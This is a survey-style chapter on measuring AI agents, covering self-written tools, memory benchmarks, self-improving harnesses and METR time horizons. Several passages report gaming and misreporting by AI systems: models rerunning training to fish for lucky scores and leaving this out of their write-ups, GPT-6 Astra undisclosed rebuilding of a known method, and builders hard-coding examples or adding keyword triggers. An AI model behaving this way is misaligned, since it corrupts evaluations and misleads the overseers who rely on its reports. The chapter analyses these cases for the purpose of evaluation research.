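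In the 2026 published version, Soni and colleagues conclude that specialist agents offer "no practical benefit" in these domains. Their evidence is weaker here because most of the specialists ran on older models. For example, OpenHands-Versa beat the best earlier result on the JavaScript bugs by 9.1 points, but it used Claude Sonnet 4 while the earlier agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single tool can also affect scores. Changing only the search service raised the score on GAIA's validation questions from 56.96% to 64.24%, mainly because the better service returned summaries and a direct answer to each query.

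### Agents that make their own tools

An agent that can write tools doesn't depend on someone else having supplied the right ones. Tam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning both to create tools and to use them. In half of the training tasks, the model saw four solved problems and wrote a Python function along with a description of its name and inputs. Its main reward was

0.5 if the code and description match + the share of 16 new problems solved with the tool

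A judging model scored the tool's quality separately. In the other half, the model had to solve a problem given only the descriptions, not the code, of one relevant tool and two irrelevant ones. It scored higher if it reached the correct answer in fewer turns. A vague description therefore lowered the model's score when it later tried to use its own tool.

The solved examples were easy and the test problems were hard, which discouraged tools that worked only on the examples. Tam and colleagues trained the model on 13 types of problem, then tested it on problems increasingly unlike those: harder problems of the same types, problems of ten new types, and problems with unfamiliar material (large tables and images).

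| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harder problems of the 13 trained types | 77.6% | 85.2% |
| Ten new types of problem | 58.3% | 79.9% |
| Tables of up to 5,000 rows | 19.7% | 40.4% |
| Questions about images | 35.0% | 42.6% |

The model wrote and used its own tools before and after training. Its score on BFCL-V4 without web search, which uses functions written by other people, rose from 45.1% to 48.6%.

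Testing only on tasks similar to the training tasks would have identified the wrong model as the best. A model of the same size that learned from a larger model's examples of running code scored 92.2% on the task types used in training, but 63.2% on the new types and 3.0% on the tables.

Scores are least stable on the tasks that differ most from the training tasks. When Tam and colleagues left out the judging model, the score on tables dropped to 18.3%, while the score on images stayed the same. When they scored each new tool on one problem instead of 16, the score on tables rose to 46.8% and the score on images fell to 32.3%.

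The model wrote new tools for each type of problem, so its skill at making and using tools carried over, not any particular tool. But one model could also use tools written by another. A model with less than a tenth as many parameters as Qwen3-4B scored 11.6% on the ten new problem types without tools, 23.4% with tools from the untrained Qwen3-4B, and 42.9% with tools from the trained version.

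## Measuring memory and the reuse of experience

A tool that an agent wrote last week is useful today only if the agent can find it again and recognize that it fits. Facts and lessons from earlier work have the same problem. "Memory" can mean any of three abilities:

- Keeping track within one long task, such as knowing which files the agent has already checked for the calendar bug.
- Recalling facts from earlier sessions, such as a customer's remark last month that she never flies before 8 a.m.
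- Reusing lessons from past tasks, such as "check that the new flight has seats before giving up the old one".

An agent's ability to keep track of a task as it works depends mainly on the context window and on what the harness trims from it. Sinha and colleagues' dictionary task tests this ability by adding steps without making each step harder. To reuse facts and lessons in a later session, an agent needs storage outside the conversation, because a new session starts without the old conversation.

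### How an external memory works

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryArena*, describe external memory as two operations added to the agent loop. Before acting, the agent retrieves some text m from the memory M. After the session, it updates M with what happened:

m = Retrieve(M, task, history so far)

M ← Update(M, trajectory)

The memory can influence the agent's actions only through the text m.

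The coding experiment by Kim and colleagues shows the steps in practice:

1. **Writing.** The agent attempts a task and the harness saves the trajectory. A model judges whether the attempt succeeded, and a wrong verdict can turn a mistake into a lesson.
2. **Condensing.** The trajectory memory keeps every command and its output. A workflow keeps a goal and the useful commands, a summary explains why the attempt worked or failed, and an insight states a general lesson without file names.
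3. **Retrieving.** An embedding model turns each note into a vector (a list of numbers), so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For a new task, the agent drafts a short plan, and the software compares the plan's vector q with each note's vector v using cosine similarity, (q · v) / (|q| |v|). The result is 1 if they point the same way. For raw trajectories, the software compares the task descriptions instead.
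4. **Inserting.** The three closest notes go into the system prompt before the agent starts.

### Recalling facts while doing a job

Older memory tests, such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval, ask questions about long past conversations. In experiments by He and colleagues, agents with near-perfect scores on such tests often failed when they had to act on what they remembered. In one task, the agent buys a television in one session and in a later session has to choose a stand that fits it. In the mathematics tasks, the agent proves or calculates something in each session that it needs in later ones. *Momento* (2026) also tests memory through tasks that depend on earlier sessions.

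With the same small GPT model doing the work, the share of tasks solved was:

| | Whole history in the prompt | Five memory systems | Search of the original text by embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 6% | 10–24% | 23% |
| Mathematics | 21% | 11–19% | 25% |
| Physics | 50% | 25–45% | 50% |

The memory systems, most of which condense the history, all beat the full history on web search but did worse than it in mathematics and physics. Web search produces very long histories, so cutting them down is useful, whereas a proof may need the exact wording of an earlier result. The mathematics and physics figures are rough because they come from only 40 and 20 tasks. The comparisons also don't show how much memory helps compared with having none, because the baseline agent had the whole history.

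### Empty, relevant and irrelevant memory

To find out whether a stored lesson helps, an evaluator should run the same agent with an empty memory, with relevant entries and with irrelevant ones. The irrelevant entries matter because any added text can change how an agent behaves.

*VibeMemBench* (2026) does this with 111 coding tasks, each run four times per condition. The relevant note comes from earlier work in the same repository, and the irrelevant text is a passage of everyday sentences.

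| Tasks solved | Empty | Relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1% | 67.1% | 63.7% |
| GLM-5 | 55.0% | 57.4% | 54.3% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 69.8% | 74.3% | 69.1% |

Two other models, tested without the irrelevant text, gained 1.1 and 3.6 points from relevant notes. None of the five results clearly differs from zero, even though the conditions favored memory. The benchmark kept only tasks where a note had already helped another model, and whoever wrote the note could see the new task's description. When four existing memory systems had to write and choose the notes themselves, 11 of 12 pairings of model and system failed to beat an empty memory.

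Most of the steps GLM-5 saved with relevant notes had nothing to do with the notes' content. Its average run fell from 77.1 steps to 66.2 with relevant notes, and to 69.3 with irrelevant everyday sentences.

*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) controls for added text by putting identical filler in both runs and adding the memory to only one. For memory m and task t,

ΔU(m, t) = reward with m − reward without m

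Each result, whether helped, unchanged or hurt, applies only to that pair of note and task, since a note that helps with one task may hurt another. *MemDelta* (2026) recommends also testing entries drawn at random from the memory. These are probably a harder control than everyday sentences because they look like real advice.

The similarity between the old and new tasks also matters. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between repeating nearly the same task, solving a new variant of it, and applying a lesson to a different task. Only the last provides much evidence about transfer between domains.

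Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Context Bench*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on bug reports linked to earlier ones. It solved 26 of 99 with no memory, 34 with a summary of the right earlier case, and 27 with that case's full trajectory, which was over 100 times as long as the summary. When it could choose from all the summaries, it solved only 22 and found the right case 36% of the time. In nearly a third of the links in the full benchmark, one code change had fixed both bugs, so some of these tests are closer to repetition than to transfer.

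### Notes shared between coding benchmarks

The notes in the experiment by Kim and colleagues had to cross a wider gap, from one coding benchmark to another. Every form of note raised the average pass@3:

| Form of memory | Average pass@3 |
|---|---|
| None | 52.3% |
| Trajectory | 53.4% |
| Workflow | 53.8% |
| Summary | 54.6% |
| Insight | 56.0% |

The 3.7-point gain from insights equals about 18 more tasks solved out of 491. Seven of those were in ReplicationBench, a set of scientific coding tasks, and none were in Aider Polyglot's programming exercises. The largest gain in percentage points, 8.3 on MLGym-Bench, came from solving one more task.

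GPT-5 examined the tasks that the agent solved only with insights, and attributed 5.5% of the benefit to a reusable algorithm. Most came from working habits, such as inspecting the code before editing it, keeping to the required output format and testing the fix. Such habits could plausibly help outside coding too. But a person could write general advice like "inspect, edit, test" without any record of past attempts, and the main comparison didn't include an agent given such advice. It therefore doesn't show that the agent needed experience to get the benefit.

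Memory sometimes hurt. Raw trajectories lowered the score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 31.5% to 27.0%. Even with insights, the agent failed some tasks that it had solved without them, for three main reasons:

- A note looked relevant but came from a different kind of problem. In one case, the agent applied a way of writing files in the language R to a C++ task.
- Advice about testing made the agent trust its own superficial checks.
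- The agent followed a generally good practice that conflicted with the task's requirements.

Models also benefited from notes written by other models, though less than from their own. On three of the benchmarks, GPT-5-mini's pass@1 rose from 51.5% to 54.3% with its own notes, to 51.8% with notes from a second model, and to 52.8% with notes from a third.

### Reusable workflows on websites

Web agents can store routines such as "search for the order, open it, then read its status". In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had an agent extract such routines from earlier tasks and reported a 51.1% relative improvement on WebArena.

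Much of that advantage seems to have disappeared with newer models. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, gave a plain agent 15 steps per task and agents with memory 10, because building and reading the memory also uses tokens. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent with workflow memory solved 39.3% of WebArena tasks using about 99,000 tokens per task, while the plain agent solved 44.8% using about 74,000. The extra steps account for only part of the gap, since the plain agent still solved about 41% with 10 steps. But WebArena's tasks are mostly self-contained, so memory has little to contribute.

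Memory may work better if it is adapted to the new task. *Beyond Retrieval* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 623 successful trajectories from WebArena, WorkArena (office software) and AppWorld (simulated apps). Each new task kept the workflow of an old one but changed details such as names and dates. Given the full trajectory, the agent solved 51.6% of the new tasks. When a model first rewrote the same trajectory as a short note for the new task, the agent solved 62.3% and used about half as many tokens. The note listed the steps that still applied, the values to look up again, the conditions for using the workflow and a final check. In the flight job, the note would keep the step "check for seats first" and list the new customer's booking number as a value to look up.

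Kim and colleagues had less success with rewriting. On three benchmarks, rewritten insights gave a pass@3 of 60.8%, compared with 63.0% for the originals. Their insights were already general and came from different benchmarks, so there may have been little task-specific detail to adapt.

### A retriever trained on mathematics

A note can match a task's topic but not the step the agent is on. Suppose a household agent has to put a hot potato in the fridge but hasn't found the potato yet. An ordinary retriever may return advice on heating food when the agent needs advice on searching.

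Chung, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InsightEmb*, trained a retriever to find advice that helps with the next step. They used only mathematics problems. A rule counted as helpful for a problem if a model solved that problem more often with the rule in its prompt. Training then minimized

loss = −log [exp(sim(q, I⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(q, I)/τ)]

Here q is the problem, I⁺ is a helpful rule, and the sum covers that rule and the rules it is compared with. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Minimizing the loss moves each problem's vector towards those of helpful rules and away from the others. A second stage trained the retriever to match problems with similar solved problems.

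They then used the retriever with an unchanged Qwen3-8B agent. With notes that each combined several rules, the results were:

| | No notes | Ordinary retriever | Mathematics-trained retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 52.9% | 54.3% | 60.7% |
| WebShop (shopping) | 31.0% | 18.4% | 31.7% |
| ScienceWorld (laboratory) | 2.4% | 7.4% | 8.0% |

The WebShop figures are average scores, and the others are success rates. In ALFWorld, the mathematics-trained retriever beat one trained on ALFWorld, which reached 57.9%, though the gap is only about four games. In WebShop, the mathematics-trained retriever was barely better than having no notes, and its main benefit was avoiding the harm that badly chosen notes did.

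Training also helped in the other direction. The ALFWorld-trained retriever was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points better than the ordinary one at finding the right rule for mathematics problems. The test did not measure whether an agent then solved the problems.

The retriever's ability to match a situation with useful advice carried over from mathematics to household work. This is transfer by training, but only in the retriever, whose weights changed. The agent itself didn't learn household work from mathematics, since its weights never changed and the household advice came from a separate collection for that environment.

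### Wrong and outdated memories

Irrelevant advice usually does less damage than advice that is relevant but wrong. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave five models different memories on 77 WebArena tasks. A memory about another task on the same website changed success rates by at most 3 points. Plausible but wrong advice, shown at every step, lowered success rates by 20.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 14.9 for Gemini 3 Flash. The models followed the wrong advice at the first step in 63–72% of runs. The drops would probably be smaller on typical tasks, because the researchers chose tasks whose outcomes were sensitive to memory.

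Correct experience can also become wrong when a tool changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a task and then a similar one, sometimes silently changing the tool in between. In one test, a calendar service renamed its "attendees" field to "guests". Agents with old experience often kept using "attendees", even when the current tool definition listed "guests". The service accepted the call and saved an event with no participants.

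In another test, the meaning of a number changed, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest, and the documentation didn't explain it. Agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time, those with valid experience 100%, and those with outdated experience 23%. An evaluator who tested only with an unchanged tool would see a large benefit from experience and miss the risk that outdated experience makes agents less successful.

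Outdated experience harmed agents' performance whether it was in the conversation, a memory file, retrieved notes or a reusable script, though the harm was greatest in the conversation. The harm grew with more practice. Agents with outdated experience succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task, but only 26% after ten.

Filtering memories before use may help. *PATH-Bench* (2026) tested a harness that keeps a retrieved item in full, reduces it to a general pattern or ignores it, and the harness consistently reduced forgetting. But a filter can't easily spot a note that became wrong when the tool changed. Xu and colleagues had more success telling the agent to read back the saved result and correct any mistake. This raised success with outdated experience from 46% to 91% when the documentation was complete and from 23% to 69% when it wasn't, but it took more than twice as many model calls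 as agents with valid experience needed.

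## Measuring self-improvement

An agent can store notes, which change only what it reads before starting a task. It can also rewrite its harness, train its weights on its own output, or invent a better way of training models. Any of these can raise its score, but so can using more computing power, seeing the grader's verdicts or memorizing the practice tasks. In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore call a gain self-improvement only to the extent that it persists on tasks the agent did not encounter while improving. They call a gain confined to the practice tasks "task fitting".

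### Four levels and their controls

| What the agent improves | What must stay the same | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, within one attempt | Weights, harness and total tokens | The same tokens spent on fresh attempts |
| Its prompts or harness code, over many attempts | Weights and computing power per task | The old harness with the same budget |
| Its weights, by training on its own output | Starting model, outside data and total computing power | Ordinary training with the same budget |
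| The method for training models | Starting model, hardware and training time | The existing method under the same conditions |

At every level, the agent shouldn't see the final test until it has finished improving.

Access to the grader matters even for a single correction. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of solving any task, learns when its first answer is wrong, and then repairs half of its failures. Its success rate rises to 85%. Starting the failed tasks again from scratch would have done better, raising the rate to 91%.

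An evaluator of harness code also has to allow for luck. Suppose an agent produces 80 versions of its harness, and each has a 30% chance of solving any task. On a 50-task benchmark, the highest-scoring version will typically score about 45%, although all 80 are equally good. Testing that version on new tasks removes this advantage. It should also get the same compute budget per task as the original, since a harness that makes three attempts and keeps the best may score higher only because it uses more compute.

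A model can train on its own output by, for example, writing thousands of Lean proofs and learning from those the checker accepts. If a stronger model supplied some of the proofs, part of the gain would come from that model. Measurements should also include the compute used to write the rejected proofs. Because the checker's results are outside information, the gain should be compared with that from ordinary reinforcement learning that uses the same number of results.

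A new training method needs one more control. The agent must not have read about the method already, or the test measures its memory.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with benchmark tests. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats this loop:

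1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favors agents with high scores and few working offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, a larger set.
5. Every agent that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

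The model's weights never change, so this is improvement of the harness. After 80 rounds, the scores were:

| | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, part | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the gain shrinks from 24 points on the tasks used in the search to 16.5 on the whole benchmark. Luck or overfitting to the search tasks would produce such a drop. There is no similar check on the SWE-bench score, because it comes from tasks that also helped to choose the winning agent.

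The best agents had better editing tools, such as one that replaces a single piece of text instead of a whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose between them, so some of the gain may come from using more compute per task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues withheld the grader's results from the agent during each task. Polyglot's public leaderboard lets agents see feedback from the real tests once and try again, so its scores aren't directly comparable with theirs.

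Two comparisons suggest that the loop itself helped. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed. When the system kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, a bad change made later progress harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored worse than their parents, so a system that discarded such agents would have lost that lineage.

Some of the improvements carried over to other coding tasks. The best agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot. That agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent and 50.0% for the one developed on SWE-bench. This may be because Polyglot tasks mostly require writing one file from scratch, which gives little practice at finding and editing code across a repository.

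The new harness also helped other models, raising the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini. These tests all involve code, so they don't measure performance on web tasks or mathematics.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later variations. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants, and Live-SWE-agent changes its own tools while working on a bug.

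### Hyperagents and the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the handwritten procedure that turns test logs into instructions for its next edit, and that procedure was designed for coding. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent that does the task and the agent that improves it are parts of one program, and the improver can rewrite both. The rules for scoring agents and choosing which ones to modify stay fixed in the main experiments.

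On the full Polyglot benchmark, the new system improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to its predecessor's. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tried the agent on two tasks outside ordinary software work. It predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. In the robot task, the agent practiced by writing rewards for walking, then was tested on writing rewards that made the robot raise its body as high as possible.

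| Score on unseen tests | Paper review | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

These figures are medians of five runs. Hyperagents clearly beat the unadapted version, but its lead over the hand-adapted one was not statistically significant. Hyperagents did remove the need for a person to adapt the system to each job.

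Measuring from the first agent's score of zero overstates the improvement in paper review. That agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and a coin flip would get half of these yes-or-no decisions right. The more impressive part of the gain is from 0.5 to 0.710.

To see whether the skill of improving agents carries over, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took improvers that had developed on paper review and robots and gave them a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They measured

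imp@k = test score of the best of k new agents − test score of the starting agent

and chose the best agent on separate validation tasks. With k = 50 and the improver frozen, the original improver gained 0.0 and the experienced ones gained 0.630. Almost all of the benefit came from the improver. Moving it alone to the new job gained 0.620, while moving only the task-solving part gained 0.100. The experienced improvers had written themselves tools for recording scores and remembering which changes had worked, and both are useful in any domain.

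But the starting agents again scored zero because of formatting, and the original improver usually failed to fix the formatting when it was frozen. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the improvers keep changing for 200 rounds, fresh improvers reached 0.610 and experienced ones 0.640, a difference that could easily be chance. The experienced improvers seem to have made gains sooner without clearly reaching a higher final level. When the search began with a good existing grader, so formatting was no longer an obstacle, accuracy on the full benchmark rose only from 56.1% to 60.1%.

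### How far the gains extend

Xu, Yang and colleagues tested Hyperagents and two other methods on six text-based games. One of the others, ACE, keeps a growing playbook of advice, and AHE revises prompts, tools and harness code. The model stayed fixed. After each agent had practiced on one game, the researchers tested it on tasks increasingly unlike the practice ones:

| Test | Cases in which the score rose |
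|---|---|
| The same tasks again | 10 of 18 |
| New tasks of the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| Harder tasks in the same game | 14 of 18 |
| Another game that needs the same main ability | 9 of 18 |
| A game that needs a different main ability (Hyperagents only) | 5 of 8 |

Most gains carried over to different tasks, but practice on one game helped with another only about half the time. Which game came first also mattered, since all three methods improved at the puzzle game Sweepmine after practice on another reasoning game, Hero, but got worse at Hero after practice on Sweepmine. These counts are rough, partly because two of the games had only five test tasks each.

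Xu, Yang and colleagues report each gain as a share of the room for improvement:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (reference score − old score)

The formula allows comparisons between games with different scales, but it gives misleading results when an agent starts close to the reference score. One such agent's score fell from 0.903 to 0.728, which the formula converts to a loss of 179%.

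### Agents that build other agents

An agent that can improve its own harness should also be able to build one for someone else. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on this in the Codex harness. In the ten "creation" tasks, the model received two example cases and a written description of the agent a customer wanted. It could submit drafts and see their scores on the examples. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six unseen cases. Every finished agent used the same underlying model, so differences in score came from what the tested model had written.

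The 50 attempts averaged 11.2 out of 100 on the unseen cases, and 20 scored zero. The eleven attempts that scored at least 90 on the visible examples averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. One of those eleven had hard-coded the two examples.

Not all of that gap is overfitting. The unseen cases were a broader test, deliberately covering requirements that the description stated but the examples left out. In addition, 58% of the unseen runs that the researchers traced failed a basic validity check, usually by crashing or running out of time. Code-quality ratings did not reveal these failures. Apart from those built by the weakest model, agents that scored zero had almost the same ratings as the rest.

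The "optimization" tasks give clearer evidence of overfitting because their practice and test tasks came from the same pool. The builder started with a working agent and tried to raise its score on an existing benchmark. Scores rose by an average of 13.1 points on the practice tasks but 1.8 on the test tasks. In one case, the builder wrote instructions triggered by keywords in the task, and the score rose 59.4 points on the practice tasks but fell 15.1 on the test tasks.

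Only three creation attempts scored above 50, two for theorem-proving agents and one for a bug-repair agent. On extracting data from websites, no model scored above 6.7. Theorem-proving and bug-repair agents didn't consistently score higher than the others, however. Three of the five theorem-proving attempts scored below 20, and agents for translating scientific PDFs scored slightly higher on average than the bug-repair agents. Scores also varied widely between repeated builds. On one task that involved adding features to an existing agent, GPT-5.6 Sol's three attempts scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5.

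### Inventing a training method

Better training methods are the most far-reaching kind of self-improvement, since every model trained later can benefit from them. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten research codebases, each with a working training or model-editing method, and four hours on one GPU to improve each method. The researchers kept only the resulting code and ran it from scratch for up to 12 hours. They ran the original code on the same hardware with the same time limit, and scored both with a hidden evaluator.

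A score of 0.1 matches the existing method, and 1 is the best possible result. The 290 attempts averaged 0.166, and 124 of them made the method worse. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, averaged 0.250.

Over half of the submissions that changed anything left the learning procedure alone and adjusted things like run length or numerical settings. Those that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the others. More capable systems may be more likely to attempt such changes, so the difference doesn't prove that attempting them helps.

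Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) measures GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a human-invented technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced the technique. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one.

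GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain by a generous measure, but it made training much slower. With training time held equal, it achieved 15%. Sol's gain seems to have come from copying older methods rather than from a new idea. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models had reported better results than these. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, just as the luckiest of 80 equally good harnesses looks like an improvement. Their records show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's write-up omitted its own reruns.

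Newer models had probably seen the paper in training, so testing them could no longer show whether they would have invented the method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without disclosing this. Owen and Bye report that even models that remembered the paper or were given it didn't match the original result, so carrying out the idea was difficult, as well as coming up with it. The test covered only one invention, and a different one might have given quite different percentages.

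Open-ended questions raise a similar problem. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that agents' recent progress in AI research has been on tasks where success is easy to verify. In two case studies, agents had six days to work on the central question of an unpublished paper, and its authors graded the output. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the article concludes that they can't yet do open-ended research.

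### Why the loop works best in code

An agent's harness is a program, so an agent that gets better at fixing code may also get better at fixing its own harness, which can lead to further gains. Getting better at booking flights has no such effect. Code is also convenient to test, because an evaluator can restore the same repository in a container, run thousands of attempts in parallel and discard the failures. The tests miss some bad fixes, but every version of the agent takes the same tests.

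Proof checkers such as Lean can grade attempts without an answer key, so an agent can practice mathematics even on unsolved problems. But unlike getting better at coding, getting better at proofs doesn't necessarily make an agent better at writing the code that improves its harness. Hyperagents is one attempt to deal with this, by letting the part of the agent that makes improvements develop separately from its skill at the task.

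Live websites lack most of these conditions. Testing 80 versions of the booking agent on 60 tasks each would require 4,800 attempts to change real flights. The evaluator can't reset the airline's database between attempts, and a version tested on Tuesday may beat Monday's only because more seats were free. Copies of websites, such as WebArena's, can be reset, but they don't change in the ways real sites do.

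When a model grades the agent, its errors can also steer the self-improvement loop toward worse agents. Suppose one version of the agent completes 30% of its bookings and another completes 25%. The judge passes 90% of real successes for both, but it passes only 22% of the better agent's failures and 40% of the worse agent's, because the worse agent writes more confident final messages. The better agent gets a reported score of 42% and the worse one 53%. A loop that selects for high scores will favor the worse agent and build on its habit of sounding successful.

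## Putting coding, mathematics and web results on one scale

A model that completes 60% of the tasks in both a web benchmark and a coding benchmark may still be much better at coding, even if the graders are accurate and the harnesses suitable. If a person needs two minutes for each web task and two hours for each coding task, equal scores reflect very unequal abilities. Adding a few easy tasks to either benchmark would also raise the model's score without any change in the model. To compare domains, a researcher has to separate the model's ability from the difficulty of the tasks.

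METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person. Epoch AI instead infers it from the scores of many models on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

### The time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR has skilled people attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An agent attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures difficulty rather than the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

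To cover multiple-choice tests as well, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, adds a term for lucky guesses:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs and h is the model's 50% horizon. The chance of guessing correctly, c, is 0 for a bug fix and 0.25 for a question with four options. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

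Take a model with a 100-minute horizon and no chance of guessing. For a 200-minute task, log₂(100/200) is −1, so

p = 1 / (1 + e^0.6) ≈ 0.35

An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. With a 50% horizon of 100 minutes and log-odds of success that fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, the agent reaches those odds on tasks that are ln 4 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter than 100 minutes. Its 80% horizon is therefore about 20 minutes.

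| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 80% |
| 50 minutes | 65% |
| 100 minutes | 50% |
| 200 minutes | 35% |
| 400 minutes | 23% |

Under the same formula, the 99% horizon is about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

With the same slope, the model from the opening example has a horizon of about 3.2 minutes on the web and 3.2 hours in coding. On a four-option test, the formula gives a score of 62.5% for tasks as long as the horizon, so a score of 60% would mean that the model's horizon is shorter than the tasks.

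The 50% chance of success at the horizon is an average across tasks, and a model can reliably solve some tasks of that length while reliably failing others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

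For the July 2025 comparison, METR converted published scores from nine benchmarks into horizons. It estimated both h and β when it had results for single tasks or difficulty levels. If a benchmark published only an overall score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon at which the formula's average prediction matched that score.

Time horizons for software, competition mathematics and science questions were all 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use, which METR measured with WebArena and the desktop benchmark OSWorld, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, about two years behind the others. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the gap, since the OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to them. But some WebArena agents read the page's underlying text, and they did badly too.

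Those levels are now out of date. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early 2026 METR had put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on software tasks at about 12 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, adding much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

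If computer use were still 40 to 100 times behind software, a 40-hour horizon in software would correspond to one of 24 minutes to an hour in computer use. METR's later horizons come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they can't show whether the gap is still that large. Browser scores have improved. Epoch AI noted that in 2025 the best system scored 42.5% on OSWorld, where people scored about 73% and took a median of 112 seconds. By December 2026, the best models scored 98% on Artificial Analysis' office tasks in a browser, 2 or 3 points less than with code.

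Near 100%, however, a large difference in horizon produces only a small difference in score. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 24-minute horizon would complete about 94% of one-minute tasks, and a model with a 40-hour horizon would complete more than 99%. The office results therefore don't show that horizons are now equal. Calculating the new ratio would require knowing how long today's browser tasks take humans.

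The gap may even have widened on harder web tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers have concentrated their training. METR's November results also suggest that models lag where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

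### How far to trust a horizon

Long tasks are scarce because people have to be paid to spend days on them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range the leading models of 2025 had reached. The topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar tasks, even unintentionally. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR labels any measurement above 16 hours on that suite unreliable.

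METR accepts that it needs more long tasks. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, which makes a similar complaint, a METR researcher argues that the wide intervals mostly reflect uncertainty about the choice of tasks, and that differences between models are generally still significant because every model faces the same tasks. This is a fair defense of ranking models on software tasks, but it doesn't justify comparing software results with web results, because the tasks differ and their errors don't cancel.

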